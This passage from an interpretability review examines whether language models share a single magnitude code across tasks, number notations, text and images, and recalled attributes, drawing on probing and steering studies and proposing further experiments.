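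They got better forecasts by estimating how later layers transform the change made by steering. They used ordinary text to fit a linear map from activations at the edited layer to activations a few layers later, where they also had a probe for each behaviour. Applying the map to a steering direction, and then a probe to the result, predicts the side effect without any steering. Among the 10% of side effects predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. The same approach could work for numeric attributes, with probes for population and elevation replacing the behaviour probes.

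Their results also suggest that removing a shared part would only partly solve the problem. One pattern, roughly a trade-off between long, detailed answers and short ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects, but about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after they removed it. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test for numeric properties, which would remove a shared small-to-large direction and measure how much control over each property remains.

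## Is one magnitude code used across tasks, notations and kinds of input?

Researchers have looked for a shared magnitude code mainly in numbers that appear in the prompt, such as the 17 and 35 in "17 + 35 =". Steering studies of birth years and populations instead involve numbers the model has to recall. For example, Emneby and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a name followed by "was born in 19", and the model had to get the decade from the name.

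A written number reaches the model as digits, so the activations at its tokens can reflect its spelling and length as well as its size. When the model recalls a number, it starts with a name and produces digits only when it answers. A model could therefore use one code for all written numbers and still represent recalled birth years and elevations in separate subspaces. Some studies of written numbers have better controls than the 2024 steering study, but they provide only indirect evidence about birth-year steering.

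One experiment by Takagi and colleagues connects numbers written in the prompt with numbers the model recalls. They showed four Llama and Qwen models example questions and answers, then asked for facts such as birth years and elevations of other entities. The models' answers correlated with the average of the example answers, even after a correction for the true value. The correlation grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models. With eight examples, the example answers also shifted the value that a PLS probe read at the final question mark. This doesn't prove that written and recalled numbers share a code, because the examples are also evidence about the likely answer. If the eight people in the examples were born in the 1700s, for instance, the 1700s are a sensible guess for an obscure name.

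### The same layout in different subspaces

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences for different tasks, such as counting ("I have a total of 3 apples"), comparing, adding, and naming the next number. They compared the activations at the number's position in the sentence, three-quarters of the way through each of four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B.

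They measured *subspace overlap* by taking the main principal components of one task's activations and computing how much of another task's variance those components capture:

overlap = variance of task B inside task A's subspace / total variance of task B

If the numbers lay along one line in each task, and the lines for two tasks had a cosine of 0.4, the overlap would be 0.4², or 0.16. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematics, most pairs of tasks had an overlap below 0.2. The tasks of naming the next number and naming the previous one overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42.

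Hu and colleagues conclude that the tasks use highly separate subspaces. An overlap of 0.2 rules out a single common subspace, but it is far above chance. Twenty random directions among Qwen2.5's 3,584 dimensions would capture about 0.6% of another task's variance.

*Procrustes analysis* compares two tasks' layouts by shifting, rotating and scaling one task's nine points to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measuring the squared distance left over. This distance averaged about 0.010, but rose to between 0.077 and 0.273 when the numbers were shuffled among the points. The shuffled comparison is essential because nine points all equally far from one another would fit perfectly in any order. The increase shows that the tasks share some relations between particular numbers.

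It is harder to tell from this study whether a linear map carries one task's code onto another's. Hu and colleagues looked for pairs of directions, one in each task, whose readings correlate. The average correlation was typically 0.80 to 0.90, but it was lower for questions about odd, even and prime numbers. However, a general linear map can nearly always carry nine points exactly onto nine others, whatever their layout. Using individual sentences instead of averages helps, but with five sentences per number there are only about 45 activations per task. If we reduced two unrelated sets of 45 activations to 20 components each, their average squared correlation would be 20/44, or about 0.45. A better test would fit the map on some numbers and try it on others.

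*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* also leaves open whether numbers, durations and distances share one magnitude code. Their layouts are all logarithmic but could still lie in separate subspaces.

### One probe for two notations

Yuchi and colleagues fitted a linear probe to predict the logarithm of a number from the activation at its last token. On prompts that mixed decimal numbers with scientific notation, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10², one probe for Mistral 7B scored an R² above 0.998. A probe fitted to both notations can succeed even if they don't share a single code, so this result doesn't show that they do.

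Suppose a decimal number with log magnitude m produces the activation ma, and the same number in scientific notation produces mb, where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1. The probe a + b gives m in both cases, even though the two notations use different directions. A probe fitted only to decimals would be a, and it would give 0 for every number in scientific notation. Fitting a probe on one notation and testing it on the other is therefore more informative than fitting it on both.

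Yuchi and colleagues report in a footnote how well probes trained on one notation work on another. The probe for decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and the probe for scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. R² can't exceed the square of the correlation between predicted and true values, so the correlations must have been at least 0.75 and 0.58. The codes for the two notations are therefore not completely separate.

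The codes for the two notations may be more similar than these scores suggest. A probe trained on only one notation can rely on details specific to that notation, much as the least-squares birth-year probe relied on directions that the model did not use. R² also drops if the probe's readings for the other notation are all too high by the same amount, even if they are in the right order.

The joint probe did much worse on numbers from scientific papers, where its R² was 0.51 and its median error rose from 2.3% to 19.06%. Numbers in papers have different roles, such as years, sample sizes and measurements, and Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these roles in different subspaces. If so, written numbers would have something like the separate codes proposed for birth years and elevations. Yuchi and colleagues did not test this by fitting a probe to each role.

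Probes can also transfer in only one direction. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that probes fitted to numbers in ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts in Llama 3.2 1B, but probes fitted to arithmetic prompts worked poorly on ordinary sentences. The successful transfer suggests a common code, in which case the failure reflects how the arithmetic probes were fitted. However, some of the ordinary sentences were about arithmetic, so the probes that transferred had partly been fitted to arithmetic too.

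Their probe combines sine waves, each of which rises and falls as the number grows, so the code they describe resembles the digit codes discussed earlier and is also not a small-to-large direction. Pushing steadily along one wave would make its reading go up and then down. The pattern does affect the output. By moving activations towards the pattern for the correct answer, they fixed up to 30% of a model's multiplication errors and 42% of its division errors, using the best edit strength for each case.

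### Pushing the answer to a sum

Sums are convenient for steering experiments because the correct answer is known and many prompts can have the same answer. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) fitted ridge probes to the logarithm of the model's answer and used the probe directions to steer Mistral 7B on 1,000 four-digit additions. They added a vector of length 2 at each of six neighbouring layers, both at the end of the prompt and at every token the model generated.

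Editing layers 14 to 19 raised the answer in 73% of cases, far more than a control that only lengthened the activation. A random direction was also tested, but its success rate appears only in a plot. In the printed example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 rose from 6455 to 12515. The same edit at layers 25 to 30 left the answer at 6455, and at layers 0 to 5 it made the model produce gibberish.

Any larger number counted as a success, so the 73% measures how often the answer increased, not by how much. Zhu and colleagues also fitted probes to subtraction problems, with similar accuracy, but did not test whether steering along the addition direction raises the answers to those problems.

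Their edits to the input numbers show that a probe can read a magnitude from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use it. At the "3" in "1234", a probe can read the value so far, 123. Copying in the activation from the same position in "9999" changed the sum as if 1234 had become 1294, with only that digit replaced, rather than as if 123 had become 999. The model apparently used the digit at that position and ignored the running total. At the end of the prompt, however, pushing along a magnitude direction did change the answer.

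### The same answer from text and images

Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether one magnitude code is shared in *Beyond the Readout*. They gave Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google that accepts images, additions and subtractions with answers between 0 and 99, either as text or as pictures of the text.

For each of the four combinations, they used DAS to find a 22-dimensional subspace at the last prompt token in layer 43 of 48. After an interchange in this subspace, with 17 + 14 as the base prompt and 17 + 35 as the source, the model should write 52 instead of 31. It wrote the source's full answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the combination. (They chose 22 because it was the smallest size they tried that kept at least 90% of the accuracy of 32 dimensions.)

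They then carried edits from one combination to another. In the next table, 100% means the edit worked as well as one in the destination's own subspace, and 0% means it worked no better than one in a random subspace.

| What they carried over | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Subspace, between addition and subtraction | 77.3% |
| Subspace, between text and images | 53.2% |
| Shift with a fitted rotation, between text and images | 71.8% |
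| Shift with a fitted rotation and scale | 91.4% |
| Shift with any linear map | 96.3% |
| Shift with a fitted scale but no rotation | 0.6% |
| Shift with a random rotation | about 0% |

In the first two rows, the researchers reused only the subspace. For example, they used the subspace found with text to copy values from one image prompt to another. In the other rows, they reused the shift itself. They took the shift that turns 52 into 71 in text, rotated it, and added it to the activation for an image whose answer was 52. They fitted each rotation on some sums and tested it on others, which avoids the problem with Hu and colleagues' linear maps.

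The second row would be close to 100% if text and images used one subspace and close to 0% if their subspaces had nothing in common, so 53.2% suggests a partial overlap. The 91.4% shows that the layouts also match closely.

The shortfall in the second row is the evidence that text and images use different directions. The failure without a rotation is less informative, because each DAS run learns its own axes within the subspace. Even two runs on the same prompts would need a rotation to line up.

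An edit weight might not transfer between text and images even when a direction does, because the shifts differ in length. In the fit, shifts were multiplied by about 0.65 to map text to images and by 1.28 to map images to text. These factors would multiply to 1 if the layouts matched perfectly, but their product is 0.83 because least squares shrinks its predictions when the match is imperfect. After correcting for this shrinkage, shifts for images are about 0.71 times as long as those for text.

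### Is it a number or the next digit?

In all four combinations, the model is about to write the same digits, so the shared code might only be preparation for writing them. Juan and colleagues tested this by splitting each subspace in two. The model computes a digit's logit from the dot product of its final activation with a fixed vector for that digit, and the differences among the ten vectors span nine dimensions. One part of each subspace contains the nine dimensions most closely aligned with these differences, and the other contains the remaining 13, which are perpendicular to all the differences.

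Removing the digit directions cut the interchange's success rate to below 1%, while removing nine random dimensions left it at 34% to 79%. Editing only the other 13 dimensions produced the source's full answer in just 3% to 6% of cases. Yet those 13 dimensions still identify the number. After fitting the rotations on 80 of the 100 possible answers, the researchers matched the remaining 20 between combinations with 75.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 38.3% with random 13-dimensional subspaces that contained no digit directions, and 5.2% with shuffled labels, close to the 5% expected from guessing.

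The 13 dimensions affected the digit after the current one. When the nine digit dimensions came from a prompt whose answer was, for example, 52 and the other 13 came from one whose answer was 57, the model wrote the number corresponding to 57 in 69.2% of cases and the one corresponding to 52 in 3.7%. When both sets of dimensions came from the same prompt, it wrote that prompt's answer 79.9% of the time. When the 13 dimensions came from an unrelated number, it wrote the number corresponding to 57 in 8.9% of cases.

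In a separate test, the researchers supplied the shared first digit and looked only at the model's prediction for the second. The most likely digit matched the one from the 13-dimensional part in 77.6% of cases. This part had almost no effect on the first digit, whose probability was about 96% with or without the mismatch.

When the two sources in an edit were numbers like 52 and 67, the model most often wrote 57, combining the first digit of one with the second digit of the other. Juan and colleagues interpret the 13 dimensions as an abstract number that the model works out first and then writes digit by digit. The edits support a narrower claim, because the model would also write 57 if the dimensions stored only the next digit.

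The matching test identified 75.5% of the 20 withheld answers, whereas knowing only the last digit would identify about 45%. The 13 dimensions therefore also carry some information about the first digit, but the edits show only that the model uses the last digit. Neither test shows that the model uses the dimensions as a magnitude.

The code also appears outside arithmetic. When the model only had to repeat a number, its activations in the 13 dimensions matched those for sums with the same answer 65.1% of the time. With equally little data, sums from different combinations matched each other 57.9% of the time. The code may therefore be present whenever the model is about to write a number, including a recalled birth year, though nobody has tested that.

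A birth year and an elevation could have separate directions at the entity's name but share a format just before the answer. In that case, steering at the name would change one property, while steering near the output would change whatever number came next. This would not explain the side effects that Heinzerling and Inui found, because they edited much earlier in the model.

Control was weaker in a second model, Ministral 3 14B, where interchanges in a 32-dimensional subspace produced the source's answer only 30% to 40% of the time. The part with no direct effect on the digits identified 93.4% of withheld answers, but random subspaces of the same size identified 72.3%.

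### Brackets, months and other ordered things

A general code for order might also cover things that are not usually considered quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compares representations of the depth of nested brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in a table, and the order of magnitude of written numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B.

The average activations are arranged differently for each of the four variables. For bracket depth and table columns, one principal component accounts for more than 90% of the variance between the averages. It takes two or three components to reach 90% for indentation and four or five for numerical magnitude, where the averages are in no clear order along those components.

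Even the bracket result may reflect only whether a token is inside any brackets, rather than a number line of depths. At layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 point in nearly the same direction, while the average for depth 0 points in a different one. A component that only separated depth 0 from greater depths could therefore account for most of the variance. The internal features that recur across tasks also respond mainly to a value of zero, such as no indentation or the first row of a table, so they look more like detectors for the beginning of a structure than a general scale.

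The study also replaced the activations' components along the three main directions for each variable. Probes then did much worse, whereas replacing random directions usually made little difference. This confirms that the information is concentrated in those main directions, but the researchers measured only the probes, not the model's output. They also did not test whether one variable's subspace works for another.

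In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) fitted separate probes in Qwen2.5 1.5B to the order of the digits 0 to 9, the months, and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic". The cosines between the three directions stayed below 0.2 at every layer, and he concludes that each domain has its own axis.

That conclusion is shaky with so few items. Many different directions fit ten digits equally well in a space of 1,536 dimensions, so two probes could point in different directions even if the model had a common axis. In some middle layers, the digit probe predicted held-out digits worse than guessing the average, so its angle to the other probes in those layers means little. A cosine of 0.2 is also well above the 0.026 typical of two random directions in this space.

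### What transfers for recalled numbers

*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compares probe directions for recalled attributes in Llama 3.1 70B. The directions for different attributes become more similar in the intermediate layers and then separate again, so the choice of layer can affect whether researchers find a shared code. Correlations between the attributes' real values could also explain the similarity.

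The next table matches each comparison with one of the four arrangements from the previous section.

| Comparison | Numbers | Edited activations? | Arrangement favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with the numbers 1 to 9 | Written | No | Separate subspaces with the same layout |
| Numbers, durations and distances | Written | Not across quantities | Same layout, but unclear whether the subspaces overlap |
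| Decimal and scientific notation | Written | No | Shared and specific parts |
| Ordinary sentences and arithmetic | Written | Only for arithmetic | A shared code, but of waves instead of one axis |
| Addition and subtraction | Written | Yes | Shared and specific parts, mostly shared |
| Text and images | Written | Yes | Shared and specific parts, with the same layout |
| Brackets, indentation, tables and magnitude | Written | Yes, but tested only on probes | Separate codes, with no transfer test |
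| Digits, months and size words | Written | No | Separate axes, weakly |
| Attributes in Llama 3.1 70B | Recalled | Not across attributes | Shared and specific parts, depending on the layer |

Zhu and colleagues' steering result doesn't favour any of the four, because they tested each direction only on the operation they had fitted it to.

The missing experiment would test whether a direction fitted to one recalled property also changes another, as in Heinzerling and Inui's side-effect test, but with effect sizes and random directions for comparison. Researchers could fit one direction to birth years and another to elevations, then shift the activations for the same towns by the same distance along each of these and along many random directions. They could then measure the probabilities of different elevations to see what share of the elevation direction's effect the birth-year direction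 reproduces. A share near 0% would favour separate codes, and a share near 100% would favour a common axis.

Testing whether separate subspaces have the same layout is harder because it requires a rule for pairing values. In arithmetic, the answer 52 in text clearly corresponds to 52 in an image. The pairing is less clear between different properties. A birth year of 1902 could correspond to an elevation of 1,902 metres, which has the same digits, or to the elevation that ranks as high among places as 1902 does among birth years. Researchers could fit a rotation under each rule and test it on entities left out of the fitting. The properties would share a code for written numbers if only the first rule worked, or a scale from small to large if only the second did.
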